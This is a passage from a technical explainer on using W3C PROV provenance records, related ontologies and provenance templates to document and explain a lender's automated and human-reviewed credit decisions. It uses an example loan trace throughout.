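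The last position in the association holds `loan:pipeline/1`, the trained model. PROV calls an entity in that position a plan, meaning a set of actions or steps that an agent intends to follow to achieve a goal. Moreau and Missier set no conditions on the form of a plan, so a recipe, a staff policy and a file of learned numbers all qualify. Because a plan is an entity, it can have its own history, and Huynh and colleagues also recorded how the lender had produced this plan. The association identifies which model the computer ran but does not describe how the model works.

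The software then checked the 0.354 against the lender's thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, and referred the application to an officer. The published graphs contain no activity for this check and no entity for the thresholds. Someone who had only the graphs could see that an officer reviewed the application, but not why the software had left the case open. A lender could fill the gap with three more lines, which are not in the original:

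```
activity(ex:check_thresholds/48)
used(ex:check_thresholds/48, ex:recommendation/48, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:check_thresholds/48, -, loan:thresholds/2019)
```

Here the dash stands for an agent that the record does not name. The record could also include each threshold's value as an attribute, which would settle a small discrepancy in the paper. In the flowchart, a score of exactly 0.20 is approved automatically, but in the text only scores below 0.20 are.

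The last part of the trace is the officer's review.

```
activity(ex:review_recommendation/48,
         [prov:type='pl:HumanLedActivity'])
used(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:applications/48, -)
used(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:credit_history/48, -)
used(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:fico_score/48, -)
used(ex:review_recommendation/48, ex:recommendation/48, -)
agent(loan:staff/112, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
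wasAssociatedWith(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:staff/112,
                  loan:policy/loan_review/2019)
entity(loan:applications/48/decision,
       [prov:type='ln:HumanDecision', ln:result='ln:rejected'])
wasGeneratedBy(loan:applications/48/decision,
               ex:review_recommendation/48, -)
wasAttributedTo(loan:applications/48/decision, loan:staff/112)
wasDerivedFrom(loan:applications/48/decision, ex:recommendation/48)
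```

These lines list what officer 112 used but not why the officer overrode the model, and PROV has no type for reasons. PROV can record when the review started and ended, but the published graphs omit these times. A regulator assessing whether the officer's involvement was meaningful could not tell from the graphs whether the review lasted twenty minutes or two seconds.

### Roles, influence and bundles

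A relation can carry more than the two things it connects. With an invented time and invented roles, two lines of the review might look like this:

```
used(ex:review_recommendation/48, ex:recommendation/48,
     2019-07-04T09:15:00, [prov:role="advice"])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:staff/112,
     loan:policy/loan_review/2019, [prov:role="final decision"])
```

A role is the function of an entity or agent in a particular activity. For example, the recommendation serves as advice in this review, but an audit of the model would examine it.

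Linked data on the web makes this harder because each of its statements connects exactly two things, leaving no room for a time or a role. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) gets around this with qualified relations. In its running example, Derek makes a chart of crime statistics for a newspaper. A plain statement links the chart-making directly to Derek, while a qualified one links it to an extra item, called an association, that points to Derek, his role as illustrator and the blog tutorial he followed as his plan. *PROV-O* encourages including the plain statement alongside the qualified one, because this makes the record easier for other programs to use.

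All seven core relations are cases of a general relation called influence, which PROV-N writes as `wasInfluencedBy`. Moreau and Missier recommend recording the specific relation wherever possible and expect influence to be useful mainly for queries, such as finding everything that fed into a decision. The word has a weaker meaning in PROV than in ordinary speech, because every usage counts as an influence. Once a lender has recorded that the review used the credit history, a program may infer that the history influenced the review, even if the officer glanced at it and gave it no further thought.

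A record can itself be unreliable, and its reader may want to know who wrote it. PROV handles this with bundles. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that is also an entity, so it can have provenance of its own. The lender could wrap up the whole trace and put its name to it:

```
bundle ex:trace/48
  // all the statements above
endBundle
entity(ex:trace/48, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(ex:trace/48, loan:institution)
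```

Moreau and Missier give an example in which Bob records the creation of a report, Alice records its revision, and a program merges their two bundles into a third. The third bundle derives from the first two, so a reader can still tell whose observations it contains. Similarly, a credit agency could publish a bundle about how it compiled the plant operator's history. A regulator could then distinguish the agency's assertions from the lender's.

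### When one entity derives from another

The `wasDerivedFrom` lines add a claim to the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines near them, because a derivation implies that the earlier entity affected the later one in some way. Moreau and Missier illustrate the difference with an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the picture, but people would not normally say that the picture derives from the paint. Usage followed by generation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a derivation.

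PROV does not define what else a derivation needs. Moreau and Missier leave it to be determined "by unspecified means", so in practice whoever designs the recording decides. Cheney (2013) formalizes the same idea in *Semantics of the PROV Data Model*, where every derivation has a path from the later entity through its generation, an activity and a usage to the earlier entity, possibly repeating these steps several times. Records generally contain many such paths without a derivation, so finding a path does not justify a program in adding one.

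The loan trace records the recommendation as derived from the full list of features, which is hard to dispute. If each feature were a separate entity, the trace's designers would have had to decide for each one whether the recommendation was derived from it. A model can receive a feature such as the applicant's state, Arizona, and give it no weight, and the `used` line would be the same in either case.

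Derivation is harder to establish for the officer's decision, because the review used four entities and nobody can observe from outside which of them made a difference. The graphs record the decision as derived from a recommendation that the officer rejected. This is the designers' judgement rather than a measurement by the software, but it is defensible because people can react against advice as well as follow it. Whether any of these derivations is a cause is a separate question.

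### What makes a record valid

A PROV record can be inconsistent, for instance if it states that an activity used a file before the file existed. Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, call a record valid if it represents a consistent history that programs can safely reason from. They recommend checking validity but do not require it. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides designed ProvValidator, an online service that checks whether records are valid.

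A checker begins by adding what the existing statements imply. The recommendation came from the model run and the review used it, so the checker may add a communication between the two activities:

```
wasInformedBy(ex:review_recommendation/48, ex:classify_loans/48)
```

Some of the permitted inferences introduce things that nobody has identified. Because the lender attributed the credit history to the agency, the checker may infer that some activity generated the history and that the agency had a role in it, but not what the activity was. Delegation supports a more useful inference. Because the computer ran the model on the lender's behalf, the lender was also associated with the run, so a program can trace responsibility from the computer to the lender.

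Derivations do not chain in this way. The features derive from the FICO score and the recommendation derives from the features, but Cheney and colleagues provide no rule for concluding that the recommendation derives from the FICO score. This is sensible, because the model might not have used the score. A program can still follow the links from one entity to the next, but the resulting path is not itself an asserted derivation.

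The checker also enforces uniqueness. If one statement gives the start of the model run and another gives its end, it merges them into a single description. If two statements give different start times for the run, the merge fails and the record is invalid. This rule applies only within a bundle, so a document would pass even if the lender and a software supplier gave different start times in separate bundles. Combining the two sets of statements in one bundle would expose the conflict.

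Next, the checker puts events in order. An entity's generation cannot come after its usage, usages and generations must fall within the life of their activity, and a derived entity must be strictly newer than its source. Finally, the checker looks for type errors, such as an entity that is also an activity, and for a few forbidden patterns, such as an empty collection with a member. The following trace is invalid:

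```
entity(py:loan_features/48)
entity(ex:recommendation/48)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:recommendation/48, py:loan_features/48)
wasDerivedFrom(py:loan_features/48, ex:recommendation/48)
```

The checker infers from the first two lines that each entity has a generation event. The third line requires the features to be generated strictly before the recommendation, and the fourth requires the reverse. Such a loop could easily arise by accident if, for example, a lender's software wrote the model's recommendation back into the feature list and kept the old identifier. Treating the list before and after the change as two entities, as with the car in Boston and Cambridge, avoids the loop.

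The ordering check does not use clock times. Records often combine data from several computers whose clocks disagree, so Cheney and colleagues rely on the order that the relations imply. If the lender dated the recommendation to 2 July, a day before the model run that produced it, the record would still be valid. A program may flag the date as suspicious, but the standard does not require this. An auditor who cares about dates, for instance because a law sets a deadline, needs a separate check.

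A record can pass all these tests and still be false. Cheney proves that every valid record fits at least one possible history, but that history may not be what actually happened. Changing officer 112 to officer 113 throughout the loan trace would leave it valid, and so would changing `ln:rejected` to `ln:approved`.

The original trace, for example, describes officer 112 as a person and the review as led by a human, although the demonstrator simulated that step. The trace accurately describes the invented lender but not what happened on the computer, and a validator would accept it either way. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a real lender could produce the same record by letting software make the final decision and logging it under an employee's number. The record would then misstate the fact on which Article 22 of the GDPR depends.

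A validator cannot detect such errors, partly because PROV gives no meaning to attributes from outside its own vocabulary. A general PROV program can infer that the review generated an entity and that officer 112 bears some responsibility for it, but not that the entity is a refusal of credit, or even a decision.

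## Vocabularies that add decisions, responsibility and legal terms to PROV

PROV's own vocabulary has no terms for decisions, reasons, rejected options, the criteria applied or the legal basis for using the data. Several research groups have tried to add some of these terms with ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things, such as questions or consents, and the relations between them, so that programs can search for them and draw simple inferences. Most of the groups' ontologies build on PROV-O, the linked-data version of PROV.

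### Questions, options and criteria

Work on a common format for decisions began at about the same time as PROV. The W3C's Decisions and Decision-Making Incubator Group spent a year considering what such a format should contain. Its final report lists four essentials: the question, the answer, who decided and when. A fuller record would add the options, the measures used to compare them and the weight given to each measure. In one of the report's scenarios, new members of a standards committee cannot work out from months of emails why the group settled earlier issues as it did.

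The incubator group ran out of time to agree on a model and recommended that a formal working group write a standard, which never happened. It left behind a sample Decision Ontology by Piotr Nowara, an invited expert. *Final Report Sample Decision Ontology* defines a decision as recognising something as the right, appropriate or best possible solution to the initial question. It allows a decision to be justified by clear criteria, but also by intuition or emotion. That is realistic for loan officers, but a lender could hardly give intuition as a reason in a refusal notice.

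The ontology predates PROV and has no link to it. Car (2017) linked the two in *Modelling causes for actions with the Decision and PROV ontologies*, because PROV could represent who did what and when, "but not why". The resulting ontology, DecPROV, has five main classes. Question and answer are PROV entities, and requirement (a criterion that an option has to meet) is a PROV plan. Decision-making and option selection (the process of considering one option) are PROV activities.

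PROV's relations describe only what happened, so they cannot link a decision to an option that the decider rejected. Treating options as activities solves this problem, because considering the rejected option did happen. In one of Car's examples, Nick takes out the rubbish. One option selection produced the plan to do so, and another, about whether to do some modelling instead, produced nothing.

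The lines below describe the review of loan 48 in DecPROV terms. They are not in the published trace, and the lending rule in them is invented.

```
entity(ex:question/48, [prov:type='do:Question',
       prov:label="Should the lender grant this loan?"])
activity(ex:review_recommendation/48,
         [prov:type='do:DecisionMaking'])
activity(ex:consider_approval/48, [prov:type='do:OptionSelection'])
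activity(ex:consider_refusal/48, [prov:type='do:OptionSelection'])
wasStartedBy(ex:consider_approval/48, ex:question/48, -, -)
wasStartedBy(ex:consider_refusal/48, ex:question/48, -, -)
entity(ex:income_rule, [prov:type='do:Requirement',
       prov:label="Loan is at most one third of annual income"])
used(ex:consider_approval/48, ex:income_rule, -)
entity(loan:applications/48/decision, [prov:type='do:Answer'])
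wasGeneratedBy(loan:applications/48/decision,
               ex:consider_refusal/48, -)
wasInfluencedBy(loan:applications/48/decision, ex:question/48)
```

In the original trace, the review itself generated the decision. PROV lets two activities generate the same entity if they do so at the same instant, so the new lines do not conflict with the old ones.

Someone with this record can look up which options the officer considered and which criterion ruled out approval. The $35,000 loan is about 39 per cent of the applicant's $90,000 income, so anyone can check the rule against the application. The rule is also specific enough to be useful in an American refusal notice. But nothing in DecPROV shows that the officer applied the rule during the review. The officer might have refused the loan on instinct and entered the rule afterwards.

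The ontology also provides no check on whether a criterion is sensible. In the example that Car adapted from Nowara, the recorded decision is to prescribe amoxicillin to a patient who has a throat infection and is allergic to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the prescription could be dangerous, but the record is still well formed.

A smaller uncertainty is how many options can succeed. Car's paper allows exactly one, while his documentation for the ontology, *Decision Provenance ontology (DecPROV)*, requires at least one. The difference would matter if an officer refused $35,000 and offered $25,000 instead.

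The Decision Ontology seems to have no active maintainer. The last update on the *decision ontology* project page is from April 2012. Nowara (2014) told the W3C mailing list that the site still had steady traffic but was very rarely updated. A community group that took over the incubator's work closed on 7 April 2023, according to the W3C's *Decisions and Decision-Making Community Group* page. DecPROV reached version 1.1 and still uses the older ontology's class names.

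### Recording explanations

*Explanation Ontology*, by Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, presents a vocabulary for describing explanations rather than decisions. It is designed for people who build AI systems and need to know what kinds of explanation their data and methods can support. Its main classes include the user, the user's question, the explanation, the system's recommendation, and the AI task and AI method that produced the recommendation. It imports PROV-O and borrows from several scientific ontologies.

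The ontology covers fifteen types of explanation, each with conditions that a program called a reasoner can test. If an explanation meets the conditions for a type, the reasoner assigns it to that type. A contrastive explanation, for example, needs a recommendation, an alternative and the facts that would have led to the alternative. A trace-based explanation needs a record of the steps that the system took, which a PROV trace could supply. In a credit example, the questions include which customers are representative and which factors contribute most to approval when present or absent. The reasoner classified the resulting explanations as data, case-based and contrastive explanations.

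Six of the fifteen types share their names with the ICO's six, and in the ontology file Das, Gruen and colleagues (2022) cite the ICO's 2019 draft guidance for the data and rationale types. The tests for these six types are fairly weak. In an example about staff retention, Chari and colleagues say the test for a rationale explanation looks for "rationales or traces" that support a recommendation. On that reading, a list of processing steps could pass as a rationale, although the ICO left rationale explanations out of its list of uses for PROV. A fairness explanation requires only a dataset and a statement of consequences, with no test for bias. The labels therefore describe what an explanation contains and do not give a lender evidence that it is adequate.

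To use the ontology for loan 48, the trace needs an explanation to describe. Suppose that the lender sent the plant operator a letter:

```
entity(ex:recommendation/48, [prov:type='eo:SystemRecommendation'])
entity(loan:policy/loan_review/2019, [prov:type='eo:Knowledge'])
entity(ex:letter/48, [prov:type='ep:Explanation',
       ep:isBasedOn='ex:recommendation/48',
       ep:isBasedOn='loan:policy/loan_review/2019'])
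```

An auditor could now ask which refusal letters relied on a model's output, which relied on the 2019 policy, and what type of explanation each applicant received. DecPROV has no terms for any of this because it describes the officer's choice, not what the lender later told the applicant. The Explanation Ontology's core model has no terms for the options the officer weighed.

It also fits this loan badly. Every explanation in the core model is based on a system's recommendation, but here the software recommended approval and the letter explains a refusal. If the lender omitted the recommendation and recorded the letter as based only on the officer's reasons, a reasoner would still infer that the letter was based on some unnamed recommendation. DecPROV, despite its age, is the better choice for decisions in which people often overrule the software.

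The Explanation Ontology has had more recent attention than DecPROV. Chari (2020) presented a first version, aimed partly at clinical decisions, and Chari and colleagues published an expanded version in the journal *Semantic Web* in 2024. The thesis *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) builds on it.

### Accountability plans and legal grounds

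A reader cannot tell from a trace alone that something is missing, such as the thresholds in the graphs of loan 48, without another source that specifies what the trace should contain. The RAInS project (Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems) at the University of Aberdeen addresses this by recording plans as well as events.

In *A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit* (2021), Naja, Markovic and colleagues present two linked ontologies. The System Accountability Ontology (SAO) describes accountability plans, which set out the information an organisation should collect about a system, and accountability traces, which record what it collected. The RAInS ontology extends SAO with terms for AI systems. Its classes include accountable agents, guidelines and logs. With both a plan and a trace, an auditor could check who was supposed to document the choice of the 20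 and 50 per cent thresholds, and whether they did.

*The Accountability Fabric* (Markovic, 2021) describes a set of tools for recording and searching this information. The tools use PROV-O, a separate vocabulary for plans called EP-Plan, and the project's own two ontologies. They are meant to establish the accountability of people, so they suit questions about a lender's staff better than questions about a model's calculations. Naja and colleagues later compared the approach with Datasheets, Model Cards and FactSheets, three common forms of documentation for datasets and models, and found that it could capture everything they covered and more.

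Version 1.1 of the RAInS ontology covered the design of an AI system, and version 2.0 added its implementation. Version 3.0, documented in *The RAInS Ontology* (Naja, Markovic and Edwards), added deployment and operation, the stages in which individual loan decisions happen. RAInS depends on SAO, which is less settled. The December 2020 edition of *The System Accountability Ontology* (Markovic, Naja and Edwards, 2020) is a specification draft.

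GDPRov applies a similar combination of plans and events to data protection law. *The GDPR Provenance ontology* (ADAPT Centre, 2017) uses PROV-O to describe what has happened and an extension called P-Plan to describe what should happen. Its classes cover personal data, controllers, data subjects, and steps such as obtaining consent and sharing or deleting data. The property `hasLegalBasis` records the legal justification for a step. If the lender operated in the EU, a regulator could ask what legal basis it had for using the credit history and whether it had shared the history with a third party. GDPRov also has a class for an organisation's procedure for handling a person's right not to be subject to automated processing.

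Most of the detail in GDPRov concerns consent, including the terms shown to the person, their agreement and its later withdrawal. A lender that relies on a contract instead would find much less to use. The ADAPT Centre produced version 0.6 as part of doctoral research. That version is dated 6 April 2018, seven weeks before the GDPR began to apply, so it predates the CJEU's rulings on credit scores and on what an explanation must contain. A lender would have to add its own vocabulary terms to cover those rulings.

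### The labels that explanations depend on

For the ICO loan project and PLEAD, Huynh and colleagues used PROV's `prov:type` attribute to attach a few labels to items in the trace, rather than designing a full ontology of decisions. `pl:HumanLedActivity` marks a step that a person led, such as the officer's review. `pl:Controlled` appears only on the loan application, presumably to distinguish data that the lender collected itself from the credit history and FICO score that it obtained from other companies. In PLEAD, `pl:Decision` marks the output that the system has to explain. Other labels are specific to the business, such as `ln:LoanApplication` for the loans and `cs:CreditRecord` for PLEAD's credit card scenario.

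The labels matter because the software finds the material for an explanation by searching for them. One PLEAD query, which Huynh and colleagues use to tell applicants which records affected their credit score, starts from a decision and follows derivations back to earlier entities. It ends with two conditions:

```
where decision[prov:type] >= 'pl:Decision'
and record[prov:type] >= 'cs:CreditRecord'
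```

Both items must carry the named labels. The older trace of loan 48 contains a decision and a credit history, but their labels are `ln:LoanDecision` and `ln:CreditReference`. A person would see that these mean much the same thing, but the query would find nothing, and the software would have no records to complete its sentence. Huynh and colleagues warn organisations that a system cannot produce some explanations if its traces lack the right labels, and they see a clear need to document the required labels.

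A missing label could also cause a false explanation, which is worse than a missing one because it is harder to notice. The loan demonstrator covers whether the lender made the decision solely by automated means. For a reviewed application, the software reports that it did not, names the officer and lists the documents used. Suppose a programmer at another lender treated the absence of `pl:HumanLedActivity` as proof that nobody had been involved. If the logging software then failed to attach the label to a real review, the lender would tell the applicant that the decision was fully automated.

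Even when present, the label does not show that the officer's involvement was meaningful, and Huynh and colleagues leave open what additional label, if any, could help establish that. Records showing which documents the officer opened and how often the officer departs from the software's advice would be better evidence.

### Following data between organisations

All the vocabularies so far provide terms for describing a decision or the system around it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) focuses more on how much of the surrounding activity a record should cover. It uses the term "decision provenance" for recording the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects, across all the systems involved. This includes decisions that people make while designing a system as well as those the system makes in use.

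Singh and colleagues worry mainly that data often pass through several organisations, each of which can see little of what happens outside it. For example, a faulty sensor in one company's equipment might supply data to a second company's model, whose prediction then triggers an action by a third. When something goes wrong, the person affected may not know which companies were involved, let alone which one made the mistake. Singh and colleagues compare the remedy to tracking parts through a manufacturer's supply chain.

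For loan 48, decision provenance would extend the record to what happened before and after the refusal. It would include how the credit agency compiled the plant operator's history and where the agency got each entry. If the lender reported something about the application back to the agency, and a second lender later relied on it, the record would connect the two decisions. Someone who found an error in the original history could then trace every decision it had affected, whereas the published trace stops at the first refusal.

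Singh and colleagues also want systems to act on this information while they run. A system might block a person's data from a fully automated model unless that person had agreed to automated decisions, or raise an alert if data started flowing to an unexpected company. A vocabulary could supply a term for consent, but somebody would still have to record the consent, send the record with the data and write the rule that checks it.

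In a footnote, Singh and colleagues distinguish their concept of decision provenance from DecPROV, which has a similar full name. DecPROV models the internal details of a single decision, including its options and criteria, while decision provenance mostly concerns a decision's inputs and outputs. Decision provenance prescribes no classes, so an organisation could implement it with plain PROV, one of the ontologies above or another format.

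Getting companies to cooperate is likely to be harder than choosing the format. A credit agency that treats its scoring method as a trade secret has little reason to send lenders a detailed history of each score. Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations could demand such records in their contracts, which may work for a large bank but is less likely to help a small lender with few agencies to choose from. A record that follows someone's data from company to company is also sensitive, so the companies would need to control who could read it.

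### The cost of overlapping vocabularies

These vocabularies overlap enough to cause confusion, but none could replace all the others. Officer 112 could be a decision maker in DecPROV, an accountable agent in RAInS and simply a person in the ICO project's trace. The term "plan" is even more confusing. In the trace, it refers to both the trained model that the computer ran and the policy that the officer followed. In DecPROV, it is a criterion for choosing an option. In RAInS, it can be a list of information that staff must collect, and in GDPRov, a procedure for handling personal data. These are all reasonable extensions of PROV's broad definition, but a query for every plan behind a decision could return models, policies, criteria, lists and procedures together.

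Esnaola-Gonzalez and Bermúdez's *FIDES* adds to the problem by proposing another ontology for making machine-learning systems accountable, which is also the purpose of RAInS. Businesses may also have their decision rules in a different format, such as Decision Model and Notation (DMN), an Object Management Group standard that Car describes as mature and very widely used by business process modellers. Car chose the little-used Decision Ontology instead because it was the only one he could find in the same formal language as PROV-O. A lender with its thresholds already in DMN would therefore have to translate them.

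Mapping a vocabulary to PROV can lose information. When Car mapped the Decision Ontology to PROV, three of the ontology's classes (context, decision and situation) had no separate counterpart in DecPROV. The mapped version could also no longer describe how people should make a decision in future, because PROV covers only the past. Someone has to write each further mapping and revise it whenever either vocabulary changes, and several of these projects depended on a research grant or a doctoral student.

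A program that doesn't support DecPROV can still follow a trace from the refusal to the credit history, because DecPROV adds only classes and uses PROV's own relations. Car chose this design on the grounds that specialised terms make a record harder for others to understand. A general PROV program could not follow the Explanation Ontology's `isBasedOn` in the same way, because it would treat the relation as an unknown attribute.

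A lender starting now would probably do better with plain PROV and a short, documented list of labels than with an ontology that tries to cover everything. The list should start with the items the lender is legally required to find, such as the decision, the personal data, the human review and the principal reasons. DecPROV's terms for options and criteria are worth adding where officers have discretion, even if the lender has to maintain its own copy of them.

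## How systems record the provenance of a decision

However good its vocabulary, a trace contains only what someone arranged to record. For the loan demonstrator, Huynh and colleagues first drafted the explanations they wanted and then worked out what the records behind them had to contain. They arrived at four general requirements. A record must allow its users to:

1. identify the types of data involved, such as a loan application or a human decision;
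2. trace an outcome back to whatever influenced it;
3. assign responsibility for actions and outcomes to people or software; and
4. identify the activities, when they happened and what they contributed to the outcome.

Type labels meet the first requirement, and PROV's core relations largely meet the next two. The fourth is harder to meet because PROV has no measure of how much an activity contributed.

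### Instrumenting the software or using its logs

The most direct way to capture a trace is to instrument the software by adding code that writes provenance statements as each step runs. Huynh and colleagues did this for the whole loan pipeline. The work is tedious and easy to get wrong. *A Templating System to Generate Provenance*, by Moreau, Batlajery and colleagues, reports that building the record of the brain-imaging workflow from the Provenance Challenges takes about 200 lines of Java. About 130 of those lines only create links, each of which must join the right two things in the right direction. Programmers also have to update this code whenever the application changes, or the record will gradually stop matching what the software does.

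A lender cannot instrument software that it cannot change, such as a scoring package from an outside vendor, but it can try to reconstruct the trace from existing logs. Suppose one log shows a request for a credit file and another shows a model run two seconds later. If both entries include the application number, the lender can safely link them. If not, someone has to match them by time, and on a busy day the match could be wrong. Logs designed for debugging may also lack facts that matter later, such as which version of the model ran.

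### Provenance templates

A provenance template is a PROV graph with placeholders. An engineer who knows PROV designs the template once, and the application only has to log the placeholders' values, called bindings. A separate program, the expander, replaces the placeholders with the bindings.

The template below is an invented example for the officer's review and omits the opening and closing lines. The prefix `var:` marks a placeholder, and the `tmpl:` attributes mark where the expander puts the times.

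```
activity(var:review, [prov:type='pl:HumanLedActivity',
         tmpl:startTime='var:start', tmpl:endTime='var:end'])
used(var:review, var:input, -)
agent(var:officer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
wasAssociatedWith(var:review, var:officer, var:policy)
entity(var:decision, [prov:type='pl:Decision',
       ln:result='var:result'])
wasGeneratedBy(var:decision, var:review, -)
wasDerivedFrom(var:decision, var:input)
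```

For loan 48, the application would log these bindings. The times are invented.

```
{"var": {
  "review":   [{"@id": "ex:review_recommendation/48"}],
  "start":    [{"@type": "xsd:dateTime",
                "@value": "2019-07-04T09:15:00"}],
  "end":      [{"@type": "xsd:dateTime",
                "@value": "2019-07-04T09:35:00"}],
  "input":    [{"@id": "loan:credit_history/48"},
               {"@id": "ex:recommendation/48"}],
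  "officer":  [{"@id": "loan:staff/112"}],
  "policy":   [{"@id": "loan:policy/loan_review/2019"}],
  "decision": [{"@id": "loan:applications/48/decision"}],
  "result":   [{"@id": "ln:rejected"}]
}}
```

The expander then produces ordinary PROV:

```
activity(ex:review_recommendation/48,
         2019-07-04T09:15:00, 2019-07-04T09:35:00,
         [prov:type='pl:HumanLedActivity'])
used(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:credit_history/48, -)
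used(ex:review_recommendation/48, ex:recommendation/48, -)
agent(loan:staff/112, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
wasAssociatedWith(ex:review_recommendation/48, loan:staff/112,
                  loan:policy/loan_review/2019)
entity(loan:applications/48/decision,
       [prov:type='pl:Decision', ln:result='ln:rejected'])
wasGeneratedBy(loan:applications/48/decision,
               ex:review_recommendation/48, -)
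wasDerivedFrom(loan:applications/48/decision,
               loan:credit_history/48)
wasDerivedFrom(loan:applications/48/decision,
               ex:recommendation/48)
```

The placeholder `input` had two values, so the expander wrote two usage lines and two derivation lines. To keep the example short, the bindings leave out the application form and the FICO score, which would add two more lines of each kind.

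The engineer wrote the template's derivation line before any officer had reviewed a file, so every decision recorded with the template will appear to derive from every document in the file, including any the officer ignored. The published trace was designed to show the decision as derived only from the recommendation.

Missing values are a more practical problem. Moreau and colleagues describe a strict mode, in which the expander rejects a template unless every placeholder has a value, and a "PROV-aware" mode, which requires only the essential values. If the lender's software failed to log the review policy, the PROV-aware mode would write a dash in its place and the record would still be valid. They recommend the strict mode particularly for debugging, but a lender has good reason to use it permanently for anything it may have to explain. A similar fault can occur when a programmer renames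 a placeholder in the template but not in the application. Moreau and colleagues prevent this by generating the logging code from the template, so that the mismatch causes an error before the software runs.

Bindings typically take up about 40 per cent as much space as the expanded record, and expanding them takes a fraction of a millisecond. An organisation can therefore store only the bindings and expand them when someone asks for an explanation, as the PLEAD software does. PLEAD needed eleven templates for its credit card scenario and seven for its school places scenario.

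If the lender builds a trace some time after the decision, an engineer may have changed the template in the meantime. The old bindings would then produce a different trace, so the lender needs to keep every version of each template. A new template also cannot recover values that the application never logged. In PLEAD, Huynh and colleagues found that some explanations needed data missing from the traces, so they revised the templates to capture it. A real lender could do the same for future applicants but not for people it had already refused.

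Open Provenance (2014) published the template format as an unofficial working draft, not a W3C standard, but any PROV program can read the expanded output. ENVRIplus, a project that tested templates with European research infrastructures, found interest in the approach but concluded that production use would require changes to existing workflows.

### Choosing what to capture

Templates don't help an organisation decide what to record. In *PrIMe*, Munroe, Miles and colleagues propose starting with the questions that users will ask. Developers then find out which component or person holds each answer, and change the application to record any answers that are missing.

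In one example, the developers of a system for screening donated organs first divide it into a hospital, a records system and a testing laboratory, and list the messages that pass between them. Someone then asks how many doctors worked on a case. None of the messages contains the answer, so the developers break the hospital down further and find that doctors enter their requests through a particular screen, which is where the system has to record the information. If only a person knows the answer, the developers add a way for that person to enter it.

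Sáenz-Adán, García-Izquierdo and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and non-intrusive provenance capture with UML2PROV*, argue that PrIMe is hard to adopt because it is separate from the methods software engineers already use. Their alternative, UML2PROV, works from diagrams in the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a common notation for designing software. It generates both the templates and the code that logs the bindings, and inserts that code into the application automatically.

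Sáenz-Adán and colleagues tested UML2PROV on a program for analysing images of DNA fingerprints, in an experiment with about 46,000 recorded operations. Saving each value to a database separately slowed the program by 6.21 per cent. Saving the values for each operation together reduced the slowdown to 1.26 per cent, and expanding the templates immediately slowed the program by 1.53 per cent. These slowdowns are small, but they were measured on one program and one personal computer. UML2PROV also captures only what the diagrams cover, and a software diagram is unlikely to include the meeting at which managers chose a 50 per cent threshold.

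### Recording how the model was made

The trace of loan 48 identifies the trained model, `loan:pipeline/1`, which has its own history. If a cleaning script had deleted every past loan with an empty mortgage field, and most of those borrowers rented their homes, the model would have learned little about renters such as the plant operator. A trace that begins with the loan application would not show this.

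A longer record might include the following lines, which are also invented:

```
used(ex:clean_data/1, ex:past_loans/2018, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:training_data/1, ex:clean_data/1, -)
used(ex:train/1, ex:training_data/1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(loan:pipeline/1, ex:train/1, -)
used(ex:validate/1, loan:pipeline/1, -)
used(ex:validate/1, ex:test_data/1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:test_report/1, ex:validate/1, -)
used(ex:approve/1, ex:test_report/1, -)
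wasAssociatedWith(ex:approve/1, loan:staff/7,
                  loan:policy/model_approval)
```

An auditor could follow these lines from the model back to the raw data, and forward to the test report and the person who approved the model. To find the deleted renters, the auditor would also need the cleaning script or a count of the rows it removed.

Plain PROV has no terms for details such as training settings or test scores. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) adds them in PROV-ML, which combines PROV with an existing vocabulary, ML Schema. PROV-ML has classes for datasets and their characteristics, features, algorithms, settings, models and evaluations, and it separates training, validation and testing. It also distinguishes what a workflow should do from what happened when it ran.

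Souza and colleagues used PROV-ML in an oil and gas project that trained models to recognise geological structures in seismic images. A user could start from a trained model and look up the oil field its training images came from and the noise filter applied to them. A lender could use similar queries to find which years of loans a model was trained on.

To record the data, programmers add a call before and after each block of the training script. One run produced about 15,000 events. With the fastest settings, recording added 8.6 seconds to a run of 21.3 minutes, or 0.67 per cent. These settings sent records to the database in large batches, whereas small batches made the run about 7 per cent slower. A crash can destroy a large batch before it is sent, but saving a copy to disk to guard against this made almost no difference to the speed. The tests used up to 48 graphics processors, which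 is more than a typical credit model needs but far fewer than developers use to train large language models.

Newer tools are meant to make this kind of recording routine. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a library that records files, settings and measurements from a training run and exports them in PROV-JSON, a version of PROV in a common data format. It works alongside MLflow, a popular program for tracking machine-learning experiments. Another tool, MLflow2PROV, converts existing MLflow records to PROV and adds the history of the code. It is probably the easier option for a lender that already uses MLflow.

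Padovani and colleagues designed yProv4ML mainly for researchers who want to repeat training runs, compare them or reduce their energy use. A lender using it would have to add much of what a regulator might ask about, such as why someone excluded certain borrowers and who approved the model. The tool does not yet record how much each training example contributed to a model. *yProv4ML* (2025), a paper on the same library, mentions this as possible future work.

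### Gaps in the record

Some steps in a decision happen outside the software. Huynh and colleagues could not generate explanations of how the lender chose its thresholds or how often it rechecked the model, because the evidence had to come from human processes outside the demonstrator. A lender can record such steps by asking managers to fill in a form, as PrIMe suggests. A form completed at the meeting is better evidence than one completed after a complaint, because by then the manager knows which reason would look best.

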